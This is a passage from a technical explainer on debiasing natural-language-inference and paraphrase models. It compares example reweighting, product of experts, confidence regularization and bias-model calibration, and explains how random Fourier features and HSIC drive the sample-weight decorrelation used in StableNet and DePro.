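Reweighting can only shift emphasis from some training examples to others, so it needs some examples that the cue doesn't solve. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding to MNLI hypotheses a token that nearly always ruled out one wrong label. The bias model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were all roughly equal and reweighting did poorly.

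Utama and colleagues proposed confidence regularization, which changes the target instead of the weight. They first train a teacher, an ordinary BERT model, and then flatten its output $t$ according to how well the bias model does:

$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-b_y}}, \qquad L = -\sum_k s_k \log p_k.$$

If the teacher's probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and the bias model again gives the correct label 0.9, the targets become about 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28. The initial gradient is $0.44 - 0.33 = 0.11$, hardly more than under product of experts, but training settles on a different answer. The main model fits these targets only if it ranks the correct label first, and the loss pushes its confidence down if it rises above 0.44. Product of experts barely penalizes a wrong answer here. If the main model gives the correct label 0.2 and the others 0.4 each, the combined probability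 of the correct label is still 0.82 and the loss is 0.20, compared with 1.61 in ordinary training.

### What else an example could teach

Suppose the premise is "The museum opens every day except Monday" and the hypothesis is "The museum never opens at weekends". The label is contradiction, which a hypothesis-only bias model can predict from the word "never". The pair could also teach a model that "every day except Monday" includes Saturday and Sunday, and that a claim with "never" has to be checked against the days in the premise. If the pair is given a weight of 0.1 in training, the model learns little of either from it.

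If the hypothesis is "The museum never opens on Mondays", the label becomes entailment. This pair requires the same knowledge, but the bias model gets it wrong, so the pair keeps nearly all its weight. Down-weighting the first pair would do little harm if the training data contained many pairs like the second, but a spurious correlation exists because such pairs are scarce.

Down-weighting also assumes that the main model would use the cue whenever the bias model can. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this on MNLI and FEVER with two kinds of bias model, one that saw only part of the input and one with limited capacity. They deleted the tokens of each example one at a time, recorded how much each deletion changed each model's output, and compared the results to see whether the two models relied on the same words. The main model relied on different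 tokens from the bias model in a third to a half of the "easy" examples, those that the bias model solved. The measure agreed well with 1,000 human judgements, though the researchers made those judgements themselves.

They conclude that down-weighting all of these examples wastes training data, but warn that the main model's evidence may be biased even when it differs from the bias model's. For example, a main model that ignores "never" may use word overlap instead, which a hypothesis-only bias model can't detect.

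Other results suggest that the down-weighted examples do teach the cue. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* tried annealing, which gradually restores these examples' influence during training by making the bias model's probabilities more uniform. With mild annealing, product of experts recovered 1.2 points on MNLI and lost 1.7 on HANS. In a test of reweighting on Quora and PAWS, the model returned to plain BERT's scores when training ended with all examples weighted equally. A model can therefore still pick up the cue late in training, even after spending most of it on the harder examples. Du and colleagues also found that biased words ranked among the four most influential words in about 80% of cases on two test sets and 68% on a third, much more often than randomly chosen words.

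A better method might therefore suppress only the examples on which both models use the same evidence. Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023) tried this in *Guide the Learner*. They estimated each token's influence from gradients and computed the cosine similarity between the two models' influence scores. They used mostly the product-of-experts loss when the similarity was high and mostly the ordinary loss when it was low.

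On MNLI, plain BERT scored 84.7% in-distribution and 62.9% on HANS. Product of experts scored 81.1% and 68.0%, and the selective method 82.8% and 68.1%. The selective method therefore recovered almost half of the in-distribution accuracy that product of experts lost and kept all of the gain on HANS, which supports the claim that some of the suppressed examples were harmless. But mixing in the ordinary loss at a fixed rate, without comparing tokens, gave 83.3% and 66.6%, so part of the recovery doesn't depend on choosing the right examples. On FEVER Symmetric v1, adding the token comparison raised accuracy from 65.2% to 67.0%, but with six runs and standard deviations of about two points, that difference could be due to chance.

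### The price on MNLI and on Quora

Down-weighting examples based on word overlap lowers MNLI accuracy only slightly. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, reweighting lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy from 84.2% to 83.5% and raised its HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 69.2%. The loss is larger with an early-stopped bias model. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, product of experts with such a model scores 80.7% on MNLI, nearly four points below plain BERT, probably because the bias model flags more examples.

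Models have less to gain from removing hypothesis-only cues. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) reports that plain BERT scores only about four points below an estimated upper limit on MNLI-hard. Utama and colleagues gained about three points on MNLI-hard with product of experts but lost 0.8 points on MNLI.

They also found that when product of experts is used to reduce reliance on word overlap, most of the new errors on MNLI are on examples the bias model classifies correctly. Adding the bias model back at test time restored the MNLI accuracy but also the poor HANS score, so the main model had not learned an adequate substitute for the cue on these examples.

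The problem is worse for Quora's question pairs, because word overlap alone is enough to label almost 80% of the training examples correctly. The bias model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the Quora examples, compared with 12% on MNLI. Reweighting would therefore leave more than half of them with less than a fifth of their normal weight. The table gives Utama and colleagues' accuracies in percent.

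| Method | Quora, paraphrases | Quora, others | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Product of experts raises accuracy by 40 points on PAWS pairs that aren't paraphrases and lowers it by 26 points on those that are. The mean of the two accuracies rises only from 53% to 60%, and a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Much of the apparent improvement is therefore a shift towards answering "not a paraphrase", though the model gets somewhat better at telling the two kinds apart. Confidence regularization preserves more of the original accuracy but changes the results on PAWS much less.

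The published comparison for reweighting is misleading because a table in *Kernel-Whitening* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2022) gives accuracies for BERT but figures for reweighting that match the F1 scores in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*. The table therefore seems to show accuracy falling from 91% to 85.5% in distribution and from 96.9% to 49.7% on PAWS paraphrases, while rising from 9.8% to 51.2% on the other PAWS pairs. F1 for paraphrases combines the share of paraphrases the model finds with the share of its "paraphrase" answers that are right.

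Reweighting lowers the F1 score for Quora paraphrases from 87.9 to 85.5. On PAWS, it raises F1 slightly for paraphrases, from 48.7 to 49.7, and from 17.6 to 51.2 for the other pairs. The model probably still finds fewer of the PAWS paraphrases, as with product of experts, but its "paraphrase" predictions are more often right. The loss on Quora is therefore real, but the apparent 47-point drop on PAWS paraphrases comes from comparing two different measures.

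### Overconfident bias models

Some of the lost accuracy comes from a poorly fitted bias model rather than from down-weighting itself. The best-fitting main model gives each label a probability proportional to its probability in the data divided by the probability the bias model gives it (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*). If the bias model is too confident, this division overcorrects.

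Suppose two labels are equally common, the cue alone makes the correct label 80% likely (odds of 4 to 1), and the rest of the input alone makes it 70% likely (odds of 7 to 3). If the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label, the combined odds are 9.3 to 1. The main model is left with these odds divided by the bias model's odds. If the bias model accurately assigns the correct label a probability of 80%, the main model is left with odds of 7 to 3, as intended. If the bias model instead assigns it 95% (odds of 19 to 1), the main model is left with odds of 0.49 to 1, or a probability of 33%. It then predicts the wrong label, even though both the cue and the rest of the input favor the correct one.

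Xiong and colleagues proved that, beyond a certain threshold, the main model agrees less often with the intended rule as the bias model's calibration error grows. Calibration error is the gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. Their method, MoCaD, calibrates the trained bias model before training the main one. The simpler calibration method divides the bias model's scores by a single learned number before the softmax. The stronger one, Dirichlet calibration, applies a learned linear transformation to the bias model's log probabilities.

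The table shows product of experts with and without Dirichlet calibration, averaged over five runs.

| Bias model | Calibrated | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain BERT) | – | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| Word overlap | no | 82.8 | 68.1 |
| Word overlap | yes | 84.1 | 70.7 |
| Early-stopped BERT | no | 80.7 | 69.0 |
| Early-stopped BERT | yes | 82.3 | 70.7 |

With a calibrated word-overlap model, down-weighting causes almost no drop in MNLI accuracy. This is the best evidence in favour of down-weighting, and it suggests that little information is lost from suppressed examples on this dataset, at least as measured by in-distribution accuracy. However, calibration doesn't always help in-distribution accuracy. The hypothesis-only bias model was underconfident to begin with, and calibrating it lowered MNLI accuracy from 83.2% to 82.7%.

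On FEVER, Dirichlet calibration raised the product-of-experts score from 84.0% to 87.1% in-distribution and from 62.0% to 65.9% on Symmetric v1. The simpler calibration lowered the in-distribution score to 82.0%. Xiong and colleagues note that label frequencies differ between FEVER's training and development data, so its in-distribution scores are a weaker measure of what the model has learned.

Product of experts can also overcorrect when the main model can predict where the bias model will fail. Clark and colleagues added one token that usually matched the label and another that showed whether the first was reliable. When the first token was random, the main model assigned the label it indicated an average probability of only 22.5% instead of 33%, so it had learned to treat the token as evidence against that label. Their remedy, learned-mixin, has the main model set how much influence the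 bias model gets on each example. This raised the average to 34.5%, but learned-mixin gains less on HANS than plain product of experts.

### The case for keeping every example

Confidence regularization avoids the accuracy loss on MNLI without a calibration step. Utama and colleagues report 84.3% accuracy on MNLI both with and without it, while accuracy on HANS rises from 61.1% to 69.1% when it is used. Nearly all of the gain comes from pairs in which the hypothesis copies a run of adjacent words (52.7% to 66.5%) or a complete clause (57.9% to 67.2%) from the premise. Accuracy on pairs in which the hypothesis may rearrange the premise's words rises only from 72.4% to 73.3%.

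The bias model explains only part of this result. When Utama and colleagues trained on the teacher's output without flattening it, accuracy on HANS still rose to 64.4%, about two fifths of the full gain. Softer targets seem to help even without a bias model to identify the biased examples.

The method needs some training examples that a model can't solve using the cue. On Quora, the bias model's high confidence makes most targets nearly uniform, and accuracy on paraphrases falls by 3.4 points. When Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data, the method reached 77.1% accuracy on the remaining PAWS pairs, compared with 71.6% for BERT trained on the same data.

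Improving accuracy on HANS could lower it on other inference data, so *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* tested MNLI-trained models on four other datasets. Confidence regularization with a word-overlap bias model raised accuracy by more than a point on two of them and lowered it by about half a point on the other two. With an early-stopped bias model, accuracy rose on all four, by an average of 1.1 points. Suppressing several cues at once may therefore generalize better than targeting one, even though it affects more of the training data.

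Later work also finds benefits from emphasizing hard examples. Du and colleagues down-weighted examples by how strongly their words correlate with a label, and report better accuracy on adversarial test data with in-domain accuracy largely preserved. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient* (Ahn, Kim and Yun, 2022) samples training examples in proportion to the size of their gradient in a bias model. This is close to reweighting because the gradient shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the right answer. The method raised accuracy on unbiased test data from 60.9% to 96.9% when trained on images of digits whose colour matched the digit in all but 0.5% of cases.

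The rare images, made more varied by random rotations and colour changes, were enough for the model to learn the digits' shapes. This is harder with sentences, because a few hundred counterexamples can't cover all the ways one sentence may contradict another. On photographs of actions such as climbing and diving, which also vary more than digits do, the same method gained only 2.2 points.

These results all concern predictions. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) examined the models' internal vectors and found that information about the cue was easier to extract after debiasing. A model's predictions can therefore stop depending on a cue that its features still encode. Decorrelation also assigns a weight to each training example, but it directly targets the dependence between those features.

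## How do random Fourier features reveal nonlinear dependence between two features?

Decorrelation is based on the idea that a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature because that feature varies with a relevant one in the training data. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known version, StableNet, for image classification, and DePro applies it to text. Both methods first need to measure how strongly any two features depend on each other. BERT-base has 768 features and therefore 294,528 pairs, so the measure has to be quick to compute. It also has to detect dependence of any shape, and ordinary covariance detects only linear dependence.

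### What covariance misses

The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Independent variables always have a covariance of zero, but so do some dependent ones. Suppose $A$ is $-1$, $0$ or $1$ with equal probability, and $B = A^2$. $A$ determines $B$, but the averages of $A$ and $AB = A^3$ are both zero, so the covariance is zero. $B$ falls as $A$ goes from $-1$ to $0$ and rises as $A$ goes from $0$ to $1$, and the two trends cancel.

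The cancellation disappears if we apply $u(x) = \sqrt{2}\cos x$ to both variables before computing the covariance. The last column of the table shows how $A$ changes if we also shift the cosine by a phase of $\pi/2$.

| $A$ | $B$ | $\sqrt2\cos A$ | $\sqrt2\cos B$ | $\sqrt2\cos(A + \pi/2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 1.190 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.764 | 0.764 | −1.190 |

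The covariance of the third and fourth columns is nonzero, about 0.094, because the cosine has the same value at $-1$ and $1$. With the phase of $\pi/2$, the function of $A$ again has opposite values at $-1$ and $1$, and its covariance with $\sqrt2\cos B$ is zero. Any single function can miss the dependence in this way, so the method draws several at random.

### Kernels, the cross-covariance operator and HSIC

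Two variables are independent exactly when every bounded function of one has zero covariance with every bounded function of the other. There are too many of these functions to check one by one, but a kernel lets us check a very large set of them with one formula.

A kernel $k(x, y)$ measures how similar two values are. Formally, it is the inner product of two lists of numbers, possibly infinitely long, one computed from $x$ and the other from $y$. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

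$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 when the values are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Every kernel comes with a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, made from weighted sums of the curves $k(\cdot, x)$ and their limits. The linear kernel $k(x,y) = xy$ gives only straight lines through the origin, while the Gaussian kernel gives a much richer set of curves.

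The cross-covariance operator $\Sigma_{AB}$ is the counterpart of a covariance matrix for these functions. Given a function $f$ of $A$ and a function $g$ of $B$, it returns their covariance:

$$\langle f, \Sigma_{AB}\, g\rangle = E[f(A)g(B)] - E[f(A)]\,E[g(B)].$$

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC, is the squared size of this operator, much like the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. It can be computed without listing any functions. In the form given by Zhang, Filippi and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing*, it is

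$$\text{HSIC} = E[k(A,A')\,k(B,B')] + E[k(A,A')]\,E[k(B,B')] - 2E[k(A,A')\,k(B,B'')],$$

where $(A, B)$, $(A', B')$ and $(A'', B'')$ are three independent draws. HSIC is large when examples that are similar in $A$ also tend to be similar in $B$.

HSIC is always zero for independent variables. The reverse holds if the kernel is *characteristic*, which means no two different distributions give the same average of the curves $k(\cdot, x)$. Strictly, the product of the kernels for $A$ and $B$ has to be characteristic, and it is if both are Gaussian. The linear kernel is not characteristic. It reduces HSIC to the squared covariance, which is zero for $A$ and $B = A^2$. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, HSIC is 0.0138 for the same pair.

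### From a kernel to random cosines

Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, found a way to replace a kernel with a short list of explicit functions. They wanted to speed up kernel-based classifiers, which could take days to train on half a million examples. Their functions are the random Fourier features (RFF). Despite the name, they are functions that one applies to a variable, not coordinates of the sentence vector $z$. Each has the form

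$$h(x) = \sqrt{2}\cos(\omega x + \phi),$$

with a random frequency $\omega$ and a random phase $\phi$ between 0 and $2\pi$. The link to the Gaussian kernel takes three steps.

1. Multiply the function's values at two points. A standard identity for cosines gives
$$h(x)\,h(y) = \cos(\omega(x-y)) + \cos(\omega(x+y) + 2\phi).$$
2. Average over the phase. The second term is as often positive as negative, so it vanishes.
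3. Average over the frequency. If $\omega$ follows a standard normal distribution, the average of $\cos(\omega(x-y))$ is $\exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$, the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1.

Bochner's theorem extends this to other kernels. Any continuous kernel that depends only on the difference $x - y$, and equals 1 when the difference is zero, is an average of cosines for some distribution of frequencies. The distribution therefore determines the kernel. Dou and colleagues specify a standard normal distribution in their formula for DePro but then say that the frequency and phase can come from "any distribution", which is too loose. If every frequency were $2\pi$, for example, each cosine would take the same value at $-1$, $0$ and $1$ and would not reveal the dependence between $A$ and $B$. A kernel is sure to be characteristic if its distribution covers every range of frequencies, as the normal distribution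 does.

In practice, one estimates the kernel by averaging the products of $D$ randomly drawn functions, and the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{D}$. Rahimi and Recht give a bound for a variant that uses a cosine and a sine at each frequency. For any two points, the estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2\exp(-D\varepsilon^2/2)$, so 738 frequencies are enough to come within 0.1 of the kernel with 95% probability. Rahimi and Recht used between 300 and 5,000 on four of their five datasets, and 50 on the other.

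### The statistic

StableNet and DePro use the cosines to estimate dependence. They draw $n_A$ functions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ for one feature and $n_B$ functions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ for the other, apply them to all $n$ examples and compute every covariance between the two lists:

$$\hat\Sigma_{AB} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u(A_i) - \bar u\big)^{T}\big(v(B_i) - \bar v\big).$$

Here $u(A_i)$ is the row of values $u_1(A_i), u_2(A_i), \dots$ for example $i$, and $\bar u$ is its average over the examples. The result is a matrix with $n_A$ rows and $n_B$ columns. The statistic is its squared Frobenius norm, the sum of its squared entries:

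$$I_{AB} = \big\|\hat\Sigma_{AB}\big\|_F^2.$$

In the example of $A$ and $B = A^2$, suppose that both variables get the same two functions, $\sqrt2\cos x$ and $\sqrt2\cos(x+\pi/2)$. With unlimited data, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.094 & 0.172 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the statistic is $0.094^2 + 0.172^2 \approx 0.038$. The second function of $A$ detects nothing, but the first one makes up for it.

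The squared covariance of one pair of random functions equals HSIC on average over the random draws. This is because the square contains products such as $u(A)\,u(A')$, which average to the kernel, as shown in the three steps above. Five functions for each variable give 25 pairs, so in this example $I_{AB}$ averages about $25 \times 0.0138 = 0.34$.

### How much computation this saves

Exact HSIC compares every example with every other, so for the 392,702 training pairs in MNLI, each feature would need a kernel matrix with about 154 billion entries. The RFF statistic uses a cross-covariance matrix instead. With five cosines per feature, this matrix needs 25 products per example, or about 10 million across the training set for each pair of features. The computation grows in proportion to the number of examples, rather than with its square as in exact HSIC.

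Strobl, Visweswaran and Zhang (2017), in *Approximate Kernel-based Conditional Independence Tests for Fast Non-Parametric Causal Discovery*, compared an exact kernel test with two RFF versions on a related problem, testing whether two variables are still dependent once a third is known. The exact test ran out of memory at 5,000 examples on their laptop. The RFF versions handled a million examples in a little over six seconds.

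Zhang, Cui and colleagues reject exact HSIC because the computation it requires grows with the batch size, the number of examples that a network processes at once. This is hardly a reason to prefer RFF at DePro's batch size of 32. Exact HSIC then takes about $32^2 = 1{,}024$ products per pair of features once the kernel matrices are ready, and RFF with five cosines per feature takes $25 \times 32 = 800$. With batches of 1,000, RFF needs 40 times fewer products.

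### Why about five functions?

Zhang, Cui and colleagues say that five functions per variable are enough to judge independence, citing Strobl and colleagues, who used five functions for each of the two variables they were testing and 25 for a third variable. Strobl and colleagues report that five were enough in every case they tried.

The simulated cases were fairly easy. To create dependence, the simulations added the same small random term to two variables and then passed each variable through a function such as a square, a cube or a hyperbolic tangent. On samples of 500, 1,000 and 2,000, the RFF tests detected the dependence about as well as the exact test.

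Five cosines can reveal dependence even though they approximate the Gaussian kernel poorly. For two points at a distance of 1, the kernel is 0.61, and an estimate from five cosines has a standard error of about 0.37. But a test only has to detect that some dependence exists, and one clearly nonzero covariance can be enough.

Using five functions is a convention, and other researchers have used different numbers. *Fourier Feature Methods for Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) proposes a test with ten functions per variable and compares it with one of Strobl and colleagues' tests, which still uses five. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of functions. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) treats both the number of functions and the bandwidth as settings to choose. Zhang, Filippi and colleagues used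 10, 50 or 200 functions, depending on the experiment, but one of their two variables was always a vector, which is harder to handle than a single feature. With ten functions and small samples, their RFF test detected a simple linear dependence less reliably than exact HSIC did.

In StableNet's experiments on photographs, a version without the cosines could reduce only linear correlation and did worse than the full method. Dou and colleagues found that DePro worked best with four times as many mapped values as original features on HANS and FEVER Symmetric v2, and twice as many on v1. That is four or two cosines per feature, if every feature gets the same number. Accuracy fell with larger numbers, so a more accurate measure of dependence did not necessarily produce a better classifier.

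### What the statistic can miss

If $A$ and $B$ are independent, the true covariances are always zero, but zero covariances for finitely many functions don't guarantee independence. Suppose $A$ and $B$ can each take seven values. If the distribution of each variable is fixed, their joint distribution can still vary in $6 \times 6 = 36$ independent directions. Setting 25 covariances to zero imposes only 25 linear conditions, so at least 11 directions remain in which $A$ and $B$ are dependent and the statistic is exactly zero. Features with continuous values allow far more such directions.

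*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (Choi and Kim, 2024) proves a stronger result for a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. With a fixed number of functions, the test flags infinitely many pairs of different distributions hardly more often than it flags identical ones, even with unlimited data. The problem goes away if the number of functions keeps growing with the sample size, however slowly. The result is relevant to HSIC because the test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions, and HSIC is that same distance between the two features' actual joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent.

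The gap matters more in training than in testing. A test only measures the covariances, but StableNet and DePro adjust sample weights to shrink them, and weights fitted to 25 particular covariances can leave other dependence in place. Drawing new functions during training would make it harder for that dependence to remain.

**The wrong bandwidth can hide nonlinear dependence.** Standard normal frequencies suit variables that vary by about one unit. Over a much shorter range, a cosine is almost a straight line, so the statistic mostly measures ordinary covariance. In the example, HSIC is about 6 times larger for $A$ paired with an exact copy of itself than for $A$ paired with $B$. If we divide all the values by ten and keep the same bandwidth, that ratio rises to about 1,200, so the curved relationship barely affects the statistic.

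Strobl and colleagues avoided this by standardizing their variables and setting the bandwidth from the median distance between examples. The formulas for StableNet and DePro use standard normal frequencies without this rescaling. The frequencies could also adapt to the data. *Adaptive Random Fourier Features Training Stabilized By Resampling* (Kammonen, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach, but to fit a function to data rather than measure dependence.

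Even a bandwidth based on the data can be a poor choice when the relationship oscillates quickly. Zhang, Filippi and colleagues tested a variable that was a rapidly oscillating sine function of the squares of two others. Four methods with Gaussian kernels, including RFF with 50 functions, performed about equally well, but a method equivalent to HSIC with a different kernel clearly outperformed all four.

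A small sample can make independent features look dependent, because their covariances differ from zero by chance and the statistic adds up the squares of those covariances. For two independent, normally distributed features with a variance of 1, and five functions for each, the statistic averages about 0.0045 with 1,000 examples and 0.14 with 32. With unlimited data, a real correlation of about 0.38 would also produce a value of 0.14.

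An independence test accounts for chance patterns, for example by shuffling the values of $B$ many times, recomputing the statistic each time and checking whether the original value is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones. StableNet and DePro minimize the statistic without such a comparison, so in a small batch, much of the dependence they reduce may be due to chance. StableNet lessens this problem by adding features saved from earlier batches.

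StableNet and DePro add up the statistic over pairs of features, so they can't detect a dependence among three or more features that doesn't show up in any pair, no matter how many functions they use. In another experiment by Zhang, Filippi and colleagues, the output depended on the sign of the product of two inputs but was independent of each input alone. Their RFF test could detect this dependence because it applied the cosines to the whole input vector. With 200 functions and 500,000 examples, it found the dependence in all 100 trials, even with 100 inputs.

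### The map does not make features independent

The RFF map makes nonlinear dependence visible to a linear measure without removing any of it. In the example, $\sqrt2\cos A$ and $\sqrt2\cos B$ are equal in every row of the table, so the correlation, which was 0 before the map, is 1 after it. Nonlinear dependence can remain too, since two cosines of different frequencies can be related by a curve. Dou and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that a kernel method "can obtain mutually independent features" by mapping them into another space, and that only linear dependence remains after the RFF map.

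DePro's results confirm that the map alone does not decorrelate features. Dou and colleagues trained an ordinary BERT model and used the same cosines only to measure the average cross-covariance of the mapped features. This cross-covariance barely fell during training, but it did fall when they also learned sample weights to reduce it.

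## How do learned sample weights remove the dependence?

Suppose a relevant and an irrelevant feature agree in most training examples. Giving more weight to the examples where they disagree can make the two features independent in the weighted data. The irrelevant feature then carries no information about the relevant one, so using it doesn't help a classifier. StableNet and DePro have no information about which features are irrelevant, so they learn weights that reduce the dependence between every pair. The approach comes from research on linear models.

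### Stable learning

*Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (2019) defines the goal of stable learning as a model with uniformly small error on any data point, even though the test distribution is unknown. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020) explain in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* that a linear model can fail at this when it lacks a term it needs and an irrelevant variable stands in for that term. For example, a crop's yield might fall when rainfall is very low or very high, a curve that a linear model has no term for. If farms with extreme rainfall also tend to buy more insurance, the model will learn that insurance predicts a low yield, and its predictions will be wrong in a region where every farm buys insurance.

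This can't happen if insurance is independent of rainfall in the training data. Kuang and colleagues took their remedy from causal inference, where researchers estimate the effect of one variable by reweighting people until those with different values of it are alike in other respects. Their method, Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR), does this for all variables at once. It looks for weights that make the covariance of every pair of variables small, where the weighted covariance of variables $j$ and $k$ is

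$$C_{jk} = \frac1n\sum_i w_i x_{ij}x_{ik} - \Big(\frac1n\sum_i w_i x_{ij}\Big)\Big(\frac1n\sum_i w_i x_{ik}\Big).$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$, and the weights average about 1. DWR alternates between adjusting the weights and fitting a regression that multiplies each example's squared error by its weight. Many sets of weights can remove the covariances, so DWR also limits the mean squared weight, which favors more equal weights.

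With unlimited data, one solution is

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\cdots p(x_m)}{p(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_m)},$$

where $m$ is the number of variables. This is how common a combination of values would be if the variables were independent, divided by how common it really is. The method in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, called SRDO, estimates this ratio with a classifier. It resamples each variable separately, which produces rows without any dependence, and trains the classifier to tell these rows from real ones. If there are equally many of both and the classifier gives a row a probability $q$ of being artificial, the row's weight is $q/(1-q)$. Unlike DWR, SRDO can also reduce nonlinear dependence.

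*A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) groups DWR, SRDO and StableNet together. All three estimate weights that make the variables independent, then train on the weighted loss. But DWR and SRDO start from a fixed list of variables, while StableNet works on features that change throughout training.

### One training step

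Learning all the weights together takes a lot of computation because the features change as the network trains. For BERT-base and MNLI, it would mean computing 392,702 vectors of 768 features, about 300 million numbers, which would be out of date after the next update to the network. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2020) also object that the number of weights grows with the training set, in *Out-of-distribution Generalization via Partial Feature Decorrelation*. This growth matters less here, since 392,702 weights are few compared with BERT's 110 million parameters.

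Zhang and colleagues therefore designed StableNet to learn weights for one batch at a time.

1. **Encode the batch.** The network turns each of the $B$ examples into a vector of features.
2. **Add saved features.** The program appends $k$ sets of features and weights saved from earlier batches, which gives $(k+1)B$ rows.
3. **Map the features.** It applies the random cosines to every feature.
4. **Learn the weights.** Starting from equal weights, gradient descent reduces the sum of the dependence statistic over all pairs of features. Only the current batch's weights change. They can't be negative, and their total stays at $B$.
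5. **Train the network.** The program multiplies each example's cross-entropy loss by its weight and updates the network to reduce the total.
6. **Update the saved sets.** It blends the current features and weights into the saved ones.

At test time there are no weights, and the trained network makes predictions as usual.

The features stay fixed in step 4 and the sample weights stay fixed in step 5, so training only changes how much the network learns from each example. It never directly penalizes the network for producing dependent features.

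Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning*, give a practical reason for using sample weights instead of penalizing HSIC directly. They studied a recommender system that represents each user by several vectors, one per interest, and tracked the HSIC between those vectors. Early in training, HSIC and recommendation quality rose together; later, HSIC kept rising while quality stalled. They concluded that a direct penalty on HSIC could make training unstable. Fei, Luo and colleagues at Tencent also learn sample weights for a recommender, and use random Fourier features to reduce the computation needed for HSIC.

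DePro applies the same idea to BERT's sentence vector, in batches of 32. Its training objective is the sum of each example's loss times its weight. Dou and colleagues call this step "weighted re-sampling", although DePro doesn't draw or discard examples. They derive it from rejection sampling, which draws candidates from one distribution and discards some so that the rest follow another. The derivation leads to the same kind of ratio as in DWR.

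Dou and colleagues say only that mini-batches repeatedly update "the global weight". They don't describe saved features or a penalty on uneven weights, and they don't report how far the weights moved from 1.

### One hundred examples

Suppose a training set has 100 examples, each with a relevant and an irrelevant variable that can be $-1$ or $1$. The two variables agree in 90 examples.

| Relevant | Irrelevant | Examples | Weight | Weighted count |
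|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45 | 0.556 | 25 |
| −1 | −1 | 45 | 0.556 | 25 |
| 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| −1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

If the variables were independent, each combination would make up 25% of the examples. The ratio above gives a weight of $0.25/0.45 = 0.556$ to examples where the variables agree and $0.25/0.05 = 5$ to examples where they disagree. In the weighted data, the irrelevant variable matches the relevant one half the time.

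The weighted set contains less information than the original, because ten examples now carry half of the total weight. Its effective sample size is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{90 \times 0.556^2 + 10 \times 5^2} \approx 36,$$

so an average computed from the weighted data is about as precise as one from 36 equally weighted examples.

### Is this still down-weighting?

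Dou and colleagues present DePro as an alternative to down-weighting. In this table, though, decorrelation and down-weighting give exactly the same weights.

Suppose the relevant and irrelevant variables agree in 90 of 100 examples, the label equals the relevant variable, and a bias model uses only the irrelevant one. If the bias model is well calibrated, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 when the variables agree and 0.1 when they disagree. Example reweighting multiplies each example's loss by one minus this probability, so the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.556 and 5 when scaled to sum to 100 over all the examples. More generally, if the variables agree in a share $p$ of the examples and both values of each variable are equally common, example reweighting and feature decorrelation both give disagreeing and agreeing examples weights in the ratio $p$ to $1-p$.

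So decorrelation has the same drawback here. Either method lowers the weight of an example that follows the usual pattern, so the model learns less from everything else in that example.

The methods differ when a bias model is overconfident. If the bias model gives a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, reweighting uses a ratio of 99 to 1. The variables then agree in only 8% of the weighted data, which is a strong correlation in the opposite direction. Exact decorrelation keeps the ratio at 9 to 1, because a higher ratio would make the variables dependent again.

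Unlike reweighting with a bias model, decorrelation doesn't use the labels when it computes the weights. Suppose an annotator gave the wrong label to an example where both variables are 1. The bias model assigns that label a low probability, so reweighting gives the mislabelled example nine times the weight of a correctly labelled one with the same values, while decorrelation gives both the same weight. In StableNet and DePro, labels still affect the weights indirectly, because they shape the features during training.

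Decorrelation also needs no bias model and no guess about the spurious cue. But because it targets every pair of features, it weakens the dependence between two relevant features, even though that dependence is harmless and may hold in any data for the task.

### The cost of removing every dependence

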